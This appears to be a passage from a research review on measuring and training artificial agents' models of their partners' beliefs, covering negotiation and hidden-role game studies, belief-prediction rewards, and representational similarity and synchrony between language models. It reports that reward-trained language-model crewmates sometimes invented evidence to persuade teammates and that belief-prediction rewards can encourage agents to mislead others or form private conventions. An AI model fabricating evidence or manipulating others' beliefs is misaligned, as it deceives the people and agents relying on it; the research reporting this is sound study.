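*Accuracy and bias in the perceptions of partner's negative emotions* applies this model to couples. It compares one person's view of their partner's feelings with the partner's own ratings for each 30 seconds of a discussion. With two artificial agents, the partner's decoded state could replace the self-ratings.

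An observer can track its partner well and still have a constant bias. *Understanding the Links Between Perceiving Gratitude and Romantic Relationship Satisfaction* gives the example of three people who rate their partners' gratitude at 4, 5 and 6, while the partners rate themselves at 5, 6 and 7. The correlation is perfect, but every guess is one point too low. Researchers can fix this error by adding a constant, which would not help an observer that fails to track its partner at all. *Love Lost in Translation* makes the same distinction between people who pay too little attention to their partners' positive emotions and those who consistently underestimate them.

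The regression works only if the observer's own belief and the partner's belief vary separately, which is another reason to include divergent trials. Random probe errors in reading the partner's belief make *b*₁ too small. If the two agents' beliefs are also correlated, some of the missing effect can show up in *b*₂, so an observer with insight into its partner may appear to be projecting.

The Mafia study by Karpov and colleagues may show directional bias. It compared each player's predictions about whether another player suspected it with the other player's private answers at the same moment. In 5,301 comparisons, players predicted suspicion 1,105 times, but the private answers showed it only 420 times, a ratio of 2.6. In two other sets of games, the ratios were 1.5 and 1.6.

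Part of this gap may come from how predicted and actual suspicion were defined. Players predicted suspicion by directly answering who trusted or suspected them, but actual suspicion counted only if the other player named them as Mafia with a confidence of at least 50. A player with vague doubts would usually have answered "unknown", as players did for 92% of their guesses in the opening round. The totals also don't show whether players were right about *who* suspected them, so they could have tracked suspicion well and still overestimated it.

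### An experiment on projection in negotiations

The negotiation study by Li and colleagues applies several of these controls. They wrote 40 scenarios about job offers and supply contracts, each with five issues to settle. Each side received its own private table dividing 100 points among the issues, so the researchers knew exactly what each side wanted. Two families of language models played the roles and swapped seats between runs. The negotiators had to be honest about their priorities in half of the runs and were free to mislead in the rest. This gave 160 negotiations, and nearly all ended in a deal.

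The researchers then kept the transcripts fixed and asked one reader model 2,880 sets of questions about them, changing one detail at a time.

| What the reader model received | Share of answers naming the other side's top priority |
|---|---|
| A negotiator's seat and payoffs | 51.2% |
| An outsider's seat | 53.8% |
| An outsider's seat, with payoffs matching those of the side it was judging | 66.6% |
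| An outsider's seat, with those payoffs inverted | 51.6% |
| Messages reworded to sound assertive | 52.5% |
| Messages reworded to sound accommodating | 47.2% |
| A note that the other side was senior | 52.8% |
| A note that the other side was junior | 52.8% |

Random guessing would score 20%. The scenarios always gave the two sides different top priorities, so a negotiator that guessed its own top priority would never have been right. The 51.2% score must therefore come mostly from evidence in the conversation. But the outsider did just as well, so taking part in the negotiation gave no measurable advantage over reading the transcript.

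Projection explains the 15-point difference between matching and inverted payoffs. Matching payoffs raised accuracy by about 13 points from its level with the ordinary outsider, while inverted payoffs lowered it by only 2. This fits Li and colleagues' suggestion that the model relies on its own interests when the evidence doesn't settle the answer. Tone had a smaller effect, and seniority had none on this question, although the reader predicted that senior negotiators would hold out for slightly more.

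The reader was weaker on other parts of the partner model. In the negotiator's role, it succeeded only 36.9% of the time in recognising the one issue on which both sides wanted the same outcome. Its estimate of the lowest value the other side would accept was off by 22.9 points on a 100-point scale.

The reader's confidence barely helped to identify its mistakes. It averaged 0.537 when the reader named the right priority and 0.520 when it named the wrong one, and it always stayed between 0.35 and 0.65. The overall average of about 0.53 is very close to the reader's accuracy across all eight conditions, 54%. By that measure the reader was well calibrated, but like the observer that always answers 0.5, it gave almost no indication of which answers were right.

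Li and colleagues' totals also allow a stricter test of the 72.5% match between a negotiator's predictions and the other side's reported belief about the negotiator's top priority, using only the cases where the other side was wrong. Let *m* be the share of all cases in which the other side was right and the prediction matched. It can't exceed 51.2%, the share in which the other side was right. The remaining matches, 72.5% − *m* of all cases, come from cases where the other side was wrong. The prediction named the negotiator's true priority in 68.8% of all cases, so another 68.8% − *m* fall in the same group but don't match. The group makes up 48.8% of all cases, so *m* must be at least 46.25%.

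So when the other side held a false belief, the prediction matched that belief in only 44–54% of cases and matched the true priority instead in 36–46%. An accuracy of 44–54% is still well above random guessing, but much lower than 72.5%.

Even this figure may be too generous, because the same reader model, given the same transcript, supplied both the predictions and the "partner's" reported beliefs. Some of the agreement may therefore reflect the model's consistency with itself, and at least some of the reported beliefs came from a model that had not taken part in the negotiation. Li and colleagues call a second reader the obvious next test. All the answers are also verbal reports.

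### Confidence in games with hidden roles

Other experiments give conflicting results on whether language models' beliefs are well calibrated. The most favourable result comes from *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026), which presents AmongUs-X, a benchmark based on the game Among Us. In the game, crewmates complete tasks and try to identify the impostors who are killing them. The tests covered 21 language models and more than 8,700 games. Before and after each discussion, every living player gave a probability that each of the others was an impostor. For the 11 models with downloadable weights, Mirakhor also recorded the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token when the model was asked about each player.

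In games between different models, the crewmates' stated probabilities had an ECE of 0.005 to 0.018, depending on the model, and their next-token probabilities had an ECE of 0.009 to 0.021. Mirakhor concludes that the stated probabilities faithfully reflect what the models believe. But a constant guess would have had an ECE of about 0.022, so good calibration was easy to achieve in this game.

Squared error shows more clearly how much the crewmates knew. For games between copies of one model, the table compares the crewmates' average squared error with the error they would get by giving every other player the starting odds of being an impostor.

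| Players | Crewmates' squared error | Squared error from starting odds |
|---|---|---|
| 4 crewmates, 1 impostor | 0.129 | 0.188 |
| 5 crewmates, 1 impostor | 0.117 | 0.160 |
| 4 crewmates, 2 impostors | 0.251 | 0.240 |
| 5 crewmates, 2 impostors | 0.224 | 0.222 |

The comparison is rough because the odds change as players die. Still, crewmates clearly learned something when there was one impostor, while their probabilities were no better than the starting odds when there were two.

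Calibration was also worse in these games between copies. The ECE for individual models rose to 0.05–0.11 for stated probabilities and 0.22–0.42 for next-token probabilities. Mirakhor attributes this to small samples, but each model supplied up to 9,000 predictions, spread over 15 groups. With that many independent predictions, chance would add less than 0.02. Dependence between predictions from the same game adds noise, but probably not enough to explain an error of 0.4. The combined results for all models stayed within 0.02 of perfect calibration, possibly because overconfident and underconfident models cancelled each other out.

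The software in AmongUs-X also helped players by checking claims about where they had been and marking some as confirmed and others as lies. In Mafia, where players had less help, Karpov and colleagues found strong overconfidence. When players gave a confidence between 80 and 100%, it averaged 89.6%, but they were right about the role only 61.4% of the time. In a set of games played by GPT-4o mini, the figures were 86.5% and 49.0%.

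Joshi found an even larger error in the chess variant. Over two batches of games, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured 62 pieces that it had given at least a 50% chance of being royal, and only one of them was. At the moment of capture, its Brier score was 0.1445, compared with 0.0203 for a guess that spread the probability evenly over the opponent's pieces. In the first batch, the high-confidence captures accounted for 99.3% of that difference.

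This is partly a selection effect. Pieces that are easy to capture are less likely to be royal, and a correct capture ends the game, so each game has at most one. But the model's beliefs were also worse than an even spread when Joshi scored every turn after the opening. No predictor Joshi tried reliably beat the even spread against this opponent, so a well-calibrated player would have reported low confidence. Four other model configurations were right in 14% to 50% of their high-confidence captures, though none made more than 24 such captures. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had also come last in a separate calibration test of 15 models, so it is probably not typical.

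These studies therefore don't give a general answer about calibration. They also measure beliefs about assigned roles and hidden pieces, which are facts about the game. AmongUs-X comes close to testing second-order beliefs, because it records how strongly each crewmate suspects an impostor. Asking the impostor to predict those probabilities would complete the test.

### When two models mean different things

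An observer can also score low because it and its partner use a variable differently. In *TriEx* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), six language models played poker against one another and against five simple programs. After each hand, the models rated every opponent from 0 to 1 on traits such as aggressiveness and risk tolerance. Each program had a fixed style, so the researchers could check whether the models ranked the programs correctly.

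All six models' rankings for aggressiveness quickly became accurate, but their rankings for risk tolerance differed, even though the models had watched similar play. The risk-tolerance ratings from DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok best matched how seldom an opponent folded, GPT's matched how often it raised, and Llama's and Qwen's matched how often it voluntarily put money into the pot. These matches are tentative, because each compares only five programs and the researchers chose the best match from several possible behaviours.

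Comparing two decoded numbers is less informative if the two models represent the concept differently. For example, the observer's estimate of its partner's risk tolerance might be 0.3, while the partner's own value is 0.8. The observer may have misjudged the partner, or the two numbers may measure different things. Using a more concrete variable, such as the probability that the partner will call a bet of a given size, would avoid this ambiguity.

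Wang and colleagues also tested whether the ratings influenced play, by raising or lowering the numbers in a model's profile of an opponent and asking the model to choose again. Changing the aggressiveness rating altered 15–32% of decisions, depending on the model. Rerunning decisions with the same profile altered 15–29%. The researchers argue that the altered profiles shifted play in the expected direction, while reruns varied at random. But increasing the opponent's aggressiveness rating and decreasing it both made Qwen raise about 4 percentage points more often. An observer's written profile of its partner can therefore be accurate and still have little effect on how the observer plays.

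## Training agents to predict their partners' beliefs

A score for an observer's partner model can also be used to train the observer. The observer predicts what its partner believes, and a program scores the prediction against a belief computed for the partner. The method comes from *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Early versions used small agents in simple games. The score can be used as a loss, which corrects the prediction directly, or as a reward, which reinforces whatever the observer did before a good score, including actions that changed the partner.

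### A target computed from the partner's history

Moreno, Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind used a loss in *Neural Recursive Belief States in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Let *S* be the state of the game and *H*(*i*) everything that agent *i* has seen and done so far. For two agents, and with orders counted from one, they define beliefs as

$$B^1(i)=p\big(S\mid H(i)\big),\qquad B^{\ell}(i)=p\big(B^{\ell-1}(j)\mid H(i)\big)\ \text{ for }\ell\ge 2$$

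The observer's first-order belief is a probability distribution over states of the game. Its second-order belief is a probability distribution over the first-order beliefs its partner might hold.

The observer learns these beliefs from recorded games. Once a game is over, the training program can use the true state and both agents' histories, much as card players can turn over their hands after a round. Training then has three steps:

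1. The observer's memory network reads the observer's own history, and a decoder learns to give the true state a high probability.
2. The same network reads the partner's history, which produces the belief the observer would have held in the partner's place. The program draws *K* samples from this belief, each a possible state of the game.
3. The observer has to predict those samples from its own history alone.

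The loss for the last step is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log p_\phi\big(s^{(1)},\dots,s^{(K)}\mid h(i)\big)\Big]$$

Here the *s* are the samples, *h*(*i*) is the vector in which the observer's network summarises its own history, and φ stands for the decoder's parameters. The loss is low if the observer gave a high probability to the samples that the program drew. (The exact value is too expensive to compute, so the researchers minimised an upper bound on it.)

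Moreno and colleagues rejected having the observer predict the vector that summarises the partner's history, because the distance between two such vectors doesn't measure how different the beliefs are. An affine map between the two agents' activation spaces would align their coordinates but not solve this problem. Moreno and colleagues also rejected the partner's full history as a target, because it is hard to model and doesn't show what the partner concluded from it. A sample from the partner's belief is a state of the game, which means the same thing for both agents.

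This target is only a stand-in for the partner's belief, since the program never reads the partner's network. Suppose the partner saw the key go into the right drawer a while ago, but its network forgets quickly and now assigns that drawer a probability of only 0.55. If the observer's network would still assign 0.8 after the same history, the target is 0.8. An observer that predicts 0.8 matches the target exactly but is wrong about its partner's belief by 0.25. The method therefore teaches an observer to account for what its partner has seen, but not for how its partner's network processes it. Such errors were possible in the experiments because each agent had its own network parameters, but the researchers did not measure them.

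### The tiger game

The number of samples matters because a second-order belief includes how certain the partner is. Moreno and colleagues show this with a game in which one door hides a tiger and the other a prize. The first player can open a door or listen. Each time it listens, there is a 50% chance that the tiger growls and reveals which door it is behind. The second player is further away and hears whether the tiger growled, but not from which door.

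The second player is the observer here. After a growl, it knows that its partner is certain, but it doesn't know which door its partner is certain about. After silence, it knows that its partner is still at 50%.

| What the observer hears | Partner's probability that the tiger is on the left | Chance that one sample says "left" | Chance that all *K* samples say "left" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A growl | 1 or 0, equally likely | 0.5 | 0.5 |
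| Silence | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5^*K* |

With one sample per belief, the two situations look the same, so the observer can't learn to tell a certain partner from an uncertain one. With ten samples, the chance that all of them are "left" is still 0.5 after a growl but about 0.001 after silence.

A probe that returns a single number has the same weakness. If it reads 0.3 for the right drawer, the observer may be sure that its partner gives that drawer a 30% chance. Or the observer may think there is a 30% chance that its partner is certain of the right drawer and a 70% chance that it is certain of the left. An unsure partner might look for more evidence, while a certain one would open a drawer at once. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to probe for the partner's certainty as well as the drawer it favours.

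In the experiment, the second player earned a point for each correct guess about whether the first would open a door or listen. Players trained with ten samples learned to play optimally, but those trained with one sample failed badly. The result was the same with a third player, who saw only whether the second was close enough to hear a growl and had to predict whether the second would commit to a guess. These games test the representation well because the guessing player's policy received only samples from its own belief model. A player that heard the growl directly could have learned that a door opens after every growl, without representing any belief.

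A larger game gave a similar result. Two opponents, who could each see only a small area of a grid, collected rocks, paper and scissors and then scored according to what they had collected. With ten samples, agents that also modelled their opponent's beliefs earned more over eight runs than agents with only first-order beliefs. The advantage disappeared with one sample. However, each further order of belief multiplies the number of samples.

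### A reward for predicting the other agents

Oguntola and colleagues used the prediction score as a reward. Because each of their agents has a labelled belief layer, the target is the other agent's actual belief vector and not a stand-in. Agent *i* predicts the vector of agent *j* by starting from its own and adding a learned correction:

$$\hat b_{i\to j}=b_i+f_j(x_i),\qquad r_i=r_{\text{task}}-\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{j}\text{loss}\big(\hat b_{i\to j},\,b_j\big)$$

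Here *x* is what agent *i* observes, *N* is the number of agents, and λ sets the weight given to the prediction. The loss is squared error for continuous beliefs and cross-entropy for discrete ones. Projection is the starting point, so if the correction is zero, the agent predicts that everyone shares its beliefs.

They tested this on a deception game with two landmarks, one of which is the target. Two "good" agents earn more when one of them is close to the target and the adversary is far from it. The good agents can infer the target from a weighted sum of their distances to it, while the adversary has to infer it from the good agents' movements.

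| Belief layers | Who received the prediction reward | Good agents' reward | Adversary's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody | 1.889 (0.23) | −15.32 (0.51) |
| All agents | Nobody | 2.209 (0.11) | −15.17 (0.29) |
| All agents | Good agents | 2.760 (0.44) | −17.78 (0.32) |
| All agents | Adversary | 1.636 (0.41) | −14.01 (0.30) |

Whichever side received the prediction reward did better, and the other side did worse. Oguntola and colleagues call these results preliminary. The figures are averages over five random seeds in a single environment, using the best settings for each configuration. According to the paper, the numbers in brackets are variances. If they describe the spread across seeds, the good agents' gain of 0.55 has a standard error of about 0.33 and could be due to chance, but the adversary's loss of 2.61 in the same comparison is far too large to be explained that way.

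It is less clear that better prediction caused these changes. The table reports rewards but not prediction accuracy. The researchers also chose not to train the predictions directly, so the score influenced them through the agents' behaviour. They did this because they wanted agents to seek out situations in which the others' beliefs would be predictable, for instance by watching the other agents or communicating with them.

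Using cross-entropy also gives the observer an incentive to make its partner certain, whether or not the partner is right. Even a perfect prediction has a cross-entropy equal to the uncertainty in the partner's belief. If the partner assigns probability 0.8 to one of two options, a perfect prediction has a cross-entropy of 0.50 nats; at 0.99, it is only 0.06. In the deception game, an adversary that is confidently wrong about the target can be predicted with low cross-entropy, and its mistake also helps the good agents. Some of the good agents' success may have come from misleading the adversary, and in some episodes they did swap landmarks. KL divergence would remove this incentive, because it is zero for every perfect prediction.

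### Making agents easier to predict

An observer can predict its partner's beliefs more accurately, without getting better at inferring them, by changing those beliefs. Suppose the partner favours the left drawer in half of all episodes and the right drawer in the other half, and the observer can't tell which. The observer's predictions will be correct 50% of the time. If the observer learns to announce "right drawer" at the start of every episode, and the partner believes it, the observer can predict "right" every time and always be correct.

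Oguntola and colleagues prevented agents from making themselves predictable by corrupting their own beliefs. They trained each belief layer only on the true state of the game and kept the reward from altering it. An agent can still change what others believe by acting in ways that change what they see.

Rewarding agents for being predictable can help them coordinate. In *ELIGN*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022) rewarded agents for doing what their neighbours expected. An agent could not see its neighbours' predictions, so it used its own prediction model as a stand-in, much like Moreno's. In one task, agents had to spread out over several goals. When they started at equal distances from all the goals, agents with this reward divided the goals among themselves, while agents without it headed for the same one.

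The average gains were modest. With four agents of two different sizes and speeds, the reward raised the team's score from 284 to 312, with standard errors of 11 to 13. With six such agents, the team scored 639, well below the 703 achieved with a rival method that rewarded curiosity. Ma and colleagues suspect that agents find it harder to predict neighbours that differ from them. They also point out that an agent can be predictable without being legible, meaning that its actions may not reveal its goal.

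Chiva Gil, Mustafa and colleagues (2024), in *Predictability Awareness For Efficient and Robust Multi-Agent Coordination*, applied the idea to robots that plan their own paths. Each robot consults a shared prediction model to find out what the others expect of it, and pays a penalty for departing from that:

$$J=\text{cost of the path}+\lambda\,D_{KL}(q\,\Vert\,p)$$

Here *q* is the robot's planned path and *p* is the predicted one, both as probability distributions. The robots settle into what the researchers call a "soft social convention", which lets them agree sooner on who goes where. Their predictions of one another become more accurate, although the prediction model hasn't changed.

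Without a task, this kind of reward can produce useless behaviour. Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025), in *Wanting to be Understood*, discuss an earlier imitation reward that compares two agents' paths. If the agents have no other reward, both can maximise it by doing nothing. A reward for agreement can also conflict with the task. *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration* (2025) reports that rewarding language-model agents for consensus often made their answers less correct. The researchers therefore trained the agents on the task alone and measured consensus only during evaluation.

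Researchers could separate improvements in the observer's inference from changes that make the partner easier to predict by testing each version of the observer on the other's episodes. They would test the trained observer on episodes recorded before training, when neither agent had adapted to the reward. If it predicts the partner better than the untrained observer did, its inference has improved. They would also test the untrained observer on episodes recorded after training. If it is more accurate on these than on the earlier episodes, the partner has become easier to predict. In the announcement example, the trained observer would do no better than chance on the earlier episodes.

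### Later work with language models

*Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes language models trained to influence their teammates' beliefs in a version of Among Us. After each message, the program asks every living crewmate whom it would vote for and records the probability that the crewmate gives to the real impostor. The speaker's reward is the change in the sum of these probabilities. If a message raises the probability from 0.25 to 0.45 for each of three crewmates, the reward is 0.6. The probabilities come from the outputs of the crewmates' own networks, not from their activations.

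Crewmates trained in this way, and also trained to identify the impostor, won twice as often as crewmates trained only to win. Most of the improvement came from learning to identify the impostor, and the reward for influence added relatively little. The crewmates sometimes invented evidence to persuade one another.

When Sarkar and colleagues trained all the crewmates at once, the crewmates sometimes developed a convention of staying silent and voting against whoever spoke, since only the impostor did. They won nearly every game at first, and their beliefs about the impostor were accurate, but they had learned nothing about weighing evidence. An impostor that knew the convention could have defeated it by staying silent too. The researchers kept this convention from forming by freezing one crewmate, so that it could not adopt new ones.

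Most other recent studies train agents to predict something easier to label than a belief:

- *Predictive Auxiliary Learning for Belief-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) trains each agent's hidden state to predict its teammates' movements and future rewards. This encourages the network to retain information about teammates that it might otherwise discard.
- *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) predicts a partner's intentions in a cooking game, such as fetching an onion, with labels from the game itself.
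- *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) predicts the partner's location and behaviour. It keeps the task reward from altering the belief module, as Oguntola and colleagues did.

Researchers have also applied the method to language-model agents that work together on practical tasks. In *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration*, Chen, Liu and Amato (2026) gave each agent a small recurrent network that summarises the situation, and trained the network to predict hidden facts about the task, the partner's next action, or both. The training labels came from the recorded episode and the environment's internal state. The table gives success rates on three of the six tasks.

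| What the added network learned to predict | Building a bridge | Using a phone's tools | Editing files |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added network | 80.6% | 59.2% | 58.9% |
| Partner's next action | 89.3% | 64.5% | 64.6% |
| Facts about the task | 84.8% | 70.4% | 71.2% |
| Both | 94.4% | 77.5% | 73.0% |

Predicting the partner helped on all six tasks, but predicting the task helped more on all of them except the one where the agents build a bridge from opposite sides. Part of the gain may come from the structured information about the situation that the added network also receives, because Chen and colleagues did not test the network without prediction targets. The test sets were small, with only three maps for the bridge.

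Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, rewarded models for working out who was on which side in Avalon, a game with hidden teams. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from about 55% to 78%. The model read partial transcripts and could not influence the players it was judging, so it must have become better at reading them. They also trained all the players on one side together in full games of Werewolf, where the score for reading other players rose from about 0.05 to 0.70. This gain is harder to attribute to better reading, because teammates that learn together can also develop private signals, as the silent crewmates did. In both experiments the models learned to identify roles that the game had assigned, not what the other players believed.

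## Similarity and synchrony between interacting models

Probes and prediction rewards require researchers to name a variable in advance, such as a role, an intention or the location of a key. Two other measures compare whole activation vectors and need no such variable. *Representational similarity* is how alike the geometry of two models' activations is when both read the same texts. *Synchrony* is how well one agent's activations predict its partner's while the two interact. Pairs that score high on either measure also tend to perform well together, but neither measure shows whether one agent is right about the other.

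### Comparing two models on the same texts

The usual measure of similarity is *centered kernel alignment* (CKA), from a 2019 paper by Kornblith and colleagues. Researchers give both models the same list of texts and record one activation vector per text. They stack model A's vectors as the rows of a matrix *X* and model B's as the rows of *Y*, then subtract the average from each column. The linear version of CKA is

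$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1.

CKA can be computed from two tables, one for each model, that show how similar the model's vectors are for every pair of texts. The score is the cosine similarity between the two tables. Each table compares a model's vectors only with one another, so the two models can use different coordinates or vectors of different lengths. Rotating a model's activations, or multiplying them all by ten, leaves the score unchanged.

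Suppose three tiny models read four words:

| Word | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Puppy | 1 | (1, −1) | −1 |
| Car | −1 | (−1, −1) | −1 |
| Truck | −1 | (−1, 1) | 1 |

Model A separates animals from vehicles, model C separates large things from small ones, and model B does both. The CKA of A and B is 4² / (4 × √32) = 0.71. It is also 0.71 for B and C, and 0 for A and C.

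If B's first number were three times as large, its CKA with A would rise to 0.99, even though A would still not represent size. CKA mostly reflects whatever varies most in the activations, so one model could lack a belief that the other holds without the score dropping much.

The example also shows why both models need the same inputs. If A read "car" second and "puppy" third while B read the words in the original order, matching the rows by position would give a CKA of 0 instead of 0.71, although neither model had changed. In a live interaction, each agent has its own instructions and private goals, so their prompts never match. Zhang and colleagues, who recorded pairs of models in role-played social scenarios, consider CKA inapplicable there for this reason. Researchers could still pair the vectors by turn and calculate CKA, but they couldn't tell whether a low score came from the models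 or from their prompts.

### Similar models in cooperative games

Potter and colleagues computed CKA for all 276 pairings of 23 downloadable models, including each model with itself. The models came from eight families and had 1 to 72 billion parameters. For each pair, they recorded activations at the last token of each text, calculated CKA for every combination of layers, and averaged the results. A model scores below 1 even with itself because the average includes comparisons between its early and late layers, which differ.

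On Wikipedia text, the similarity scores ranged from 0.106 to 0.92. The least similar pair was two Gemma models of different sizes, although models from the same family were usually more similar than models from different families. Gemma's unusually large activations may be one reason for the low score, if a few directions dominate them.

Each pair then played four games that reward cooperation. The last column shows a regression estimate of how much the players' results rose as similarity went from 0 to 1. The ranges cover four sets of texts used to measure similarity.

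| Game | Rules | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Word guessing | One player picks a word with a given first letter and offers a one-word hint; the other guesses the word | 58–88% |
| Public good | Both pay into a pot, which grows by 30% and is split equally | 30–35% |
| Divide a dollar | Both name a sum and receive it only if the total is at most a dollar | 14–30% |
| Beauty contest | Both pick a number from 0 to 100 and aim for two-thirds of the average | 3–5% |

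No real pair of models has a similarity of 0. Over the range of similarities that Potter and colleagues observed on Wikipedia text, the most similar pairs made about 66% more correct guesses in the word game than the least similar pairs.

A strong model might win more often and also resemble many others. The regression allows for this by giving each model its own adjustment:

$$Y_{ij}=\alpha+\beta\,\text{CKA}_{ij}+u_i+v_j+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

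Here *Y* is the result for models *i* and *j*, *u* and *v* account for each model's general performance, and β is the effect of similarity. The effect also remained when the researchers controlled for the gap between the two models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. In another analysis, they controlled for whether the two were the same model, came from the same family, shared a tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) or differed in size. Similarity was still the strongest predictor of cooperation. The difference between the least and most similar pairs in that analysis was only 0.06 standard deviations, though combining games with very different scores may have made it look smaller than it was.

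Ability is therefore an unlikely explanation, but shared training remains plausible. There is no direct measure of how much two models' training data overlap, and Potter and colleagues suggest that similarity may be a useful indicator of such hidden factors. They did not alter any model's similarity to test whether cooperation changed.

Two rounds of the word game suggest how shared training could help. Falcon3-10B chose "moon" and gave the hint "night", and gpt-oss-20b guessed "midnight". When gpt-oss-20b played with itself, it chose "mystery", gave the hint "puzzle" and guessed "mystery". A guesser can succeed by projection, choosing the word for which it would have given the same hint. This works well when both players associate the same words with each other.

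The results for individual layers fit this explanation. Cooperation was most strongly linked to similarity in the first third of the layers. Potter and colleagues attribute this to a shared grounding in words and their meanings. If similar pairs do better because of projection, their advantage should shrink on divergent trials, which the four games did not include.

The beauty contest rewards an accurate partner model more directly. If the partner picks *x* and the observer picks *y*, the observer scores 100 − |2*y* − *x*|/3, so its best choice is half the number it expects from its partner. Yet similarity had its smallest effect in this game, and the effect was no longer significant (*p* = 0.178) once the researchers controlled for the difference between the two players' numbers. They point out that the game has a single equilibrium, in which both players pick 0, and that gpt-oss-20b picked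 0 whatever its partner did, which left little room for similarity to matter.

In the public good and dollar games, similarity remained significant after the same control. But a high total in the public good game mainly shows that the players were willing to contribute. Two players who put in everything for five rounds each turn $100 into $371 without needing to predict each other. After each round of the three number games, the players also saw each other's choice and the reasoning behind it, so they could learn a lot about their partner from the text.

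In four creative writing tasks, the two models in each pair brainstormed separately, read the combined ideas and then wrote a final version. More similar pairs produced fewer distinct responses. The effect was largest for haiku, where an increase in similarity from 0 to 1 meant 3.4 fewer distinct poems out of ten. Writing quality showed no consistent trend. More similar partners also changed each other's work less, in that a model's final version had more in common with what it wrote from its own ideas alone. This would be expected if similar models brainstorm similar things.

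### Predicting one agent's activations from its partner's

Zhang and colleagues computed their synchrony score from recordings of the interaction itself. They fitted an affine map by ridge regression, as researchers do to move probes between models, but the two vectors in each training pair came from different prompts. One was the first speaker's state just before it wrote a message, and the other was the second speaker's state just before it replied. For the reverse direction, they predicted the first speaker's state on its next turn.

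They then tested each map on interactions that it had not been trained on, using the share of variance explained:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\text{squared error of the map's predictions}}{\text{squared error of always predicting the average}}$$

A map that does worse than the average gives a negative number, which can happen on new data. Zhang and colleagues fitted a map for every combination of layers. For each layer of A, they kept the best result over B's layers, replaced it with zero if it was negative, and averaged:

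$$\text{Sync}(A\to B)=\frac{1}{L_A}\sum_{l_A=1}^{L_A}\max\Big\{0,\;\max_{l_B}R^2(l_A\to l_B)\Big\}$$

Here *L* is the number of layers in A. If A has three layers with best results of 0.6, 0.3 and −0.2, the score is (0.6 + 0.3 + 0)/3 = 0.3. If the score from B to A is 0.5, the pair's synchrony is the average of the two scores, 0.4.

An observer could be perfectly synchronized with its partner and still be wrong about the partner's belief every time. Suppose the observer always represents that belief backwards, as 0.2 when the partner is at 0.8 and as 0.7 when the partner is at 0.3. A map that subtracts the observer's number from 1 predicts the partner's belief exactly, so *R*² is 1.

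Conversely, a good partner model could add almost nothing to the synchrony score, because the score gives equal weight to every number in the target vector. A layer of Mistral-7B has 4,096 of these numbers, so if one of them held the partner's belief, predicting it perfectly would add only about 0.0002 to *R*².

Zhang and colleagues tested 21 pairs made from three Mistral and three Llama models, again including each model paired with itself. For each pair, they used 6,500 pairs of recordings from conversations of up to eight turns. Synchrony was 0.46 for two copies of Mistral-7B v0.2 and 0.75 for two copies of Llama-3-8B. A mixed pair of these two models scored 0.55, higher than the two Mistral copies, so the score doesn't measure only how alike two models are.

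The researchers used two controls to test what the score depends on. In one, a passive agent received the same background and conversation as the first speaker but was not instructed to take part, and its activations predicted the partner's much less well. In the other, they paired each state with one from the partner several turns later, and synchrony fell sharply. A shared scenario or a fixed resemblance between the models should have kept synchrony high despite the delay, so neither can account for most of the score.

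A simpler explanation is that the message itself may produce the synchrony, even if neither agent represents anything about its partner. Just before the first speaker writes its message, its activations already contain information about what it will write. Once the partner reads the message, the partner's activations reflect the same content, so one state can predict the other. This would also explain both controls, because the passive agent had no message to prepare, and a message matters less several turns later. To test this, researchers could replace the message with a different one before the partner reads it. If the first speaker's original state then stopped predicting the partner's, the synchrony must have come through the message.

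### Synchrony and social performance

Zhang and colleagues also had another model, gpt-oss-120b, rate the conversations on seven aspects, such as whether each agent achieved its goal, kept its secrets and behaved believably. Synchrony correlated strongly with the overall rating. But newer models scored higher on both, so the researchers controlled for two general abilities.

| Pairs | Number of pairs | Correlation | After controlling for instruction-following | After controlling for long-context reasoning |
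|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both Mistral | 6 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| One of each | 9 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Both Llama | 6 | 0.99 | 0.27 | 0.99 |

Accounting for instruction-following removed most of the relationship in the Llama family. Llama-2 is older than the other two models, and a model that often ignores its instructions will probably perform badly and be harder to predict.

Zhang and colleagues describe the remaining correlations as positive and significant. But with only six pairs and one control variable, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level, and neither 0.81 nor 0.27 does. The six pairs also aren't independent, since they come from three models. The ratings are uncertain too, because gpt-oss-120b's ratings had a correlation with human ones of 0.60 for achieving goals but only 0.22 for following social rules.

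An experiment in the paper's appendix comes closer to checking an observer against its partner. Mistral-7B v0.3 and Llama-3-8B had to begin each turn by naming their emotion, from a list of eight, and the type of action they were taking, such as asserting or promising. The listener never saw these labels. The researchers recorded the probability the speaker gave to each emotion, then trained a decoder to predict those probabilities from the listener's activations.

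The decoder predicted the partner's previous and next emotions better than a baseline that always gave the average probabilities, but it was only slightly better than the baseline at predicting the partner's next action. The target here is the partner's own distribution over emotions rather than a label the researchers assigned, which is rare in this field.

But a cheerful message reveals a cheerful emotion, so the decoder may have predicted the emotion from the tone of the conversation. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the agents reason about each other's mental states, but supporting this would need a baseline from a third model that only reads the transcript. The labels may also reflect the role the partner was playing more than any state that guided its actions.

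### Removing the shared activity

None of the results so far show that synchrony affects what an agent does. After studying synchrony in mice, Zhang, Phi and colleagues tested for this effect in small game-playing agents (*Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, 2025).

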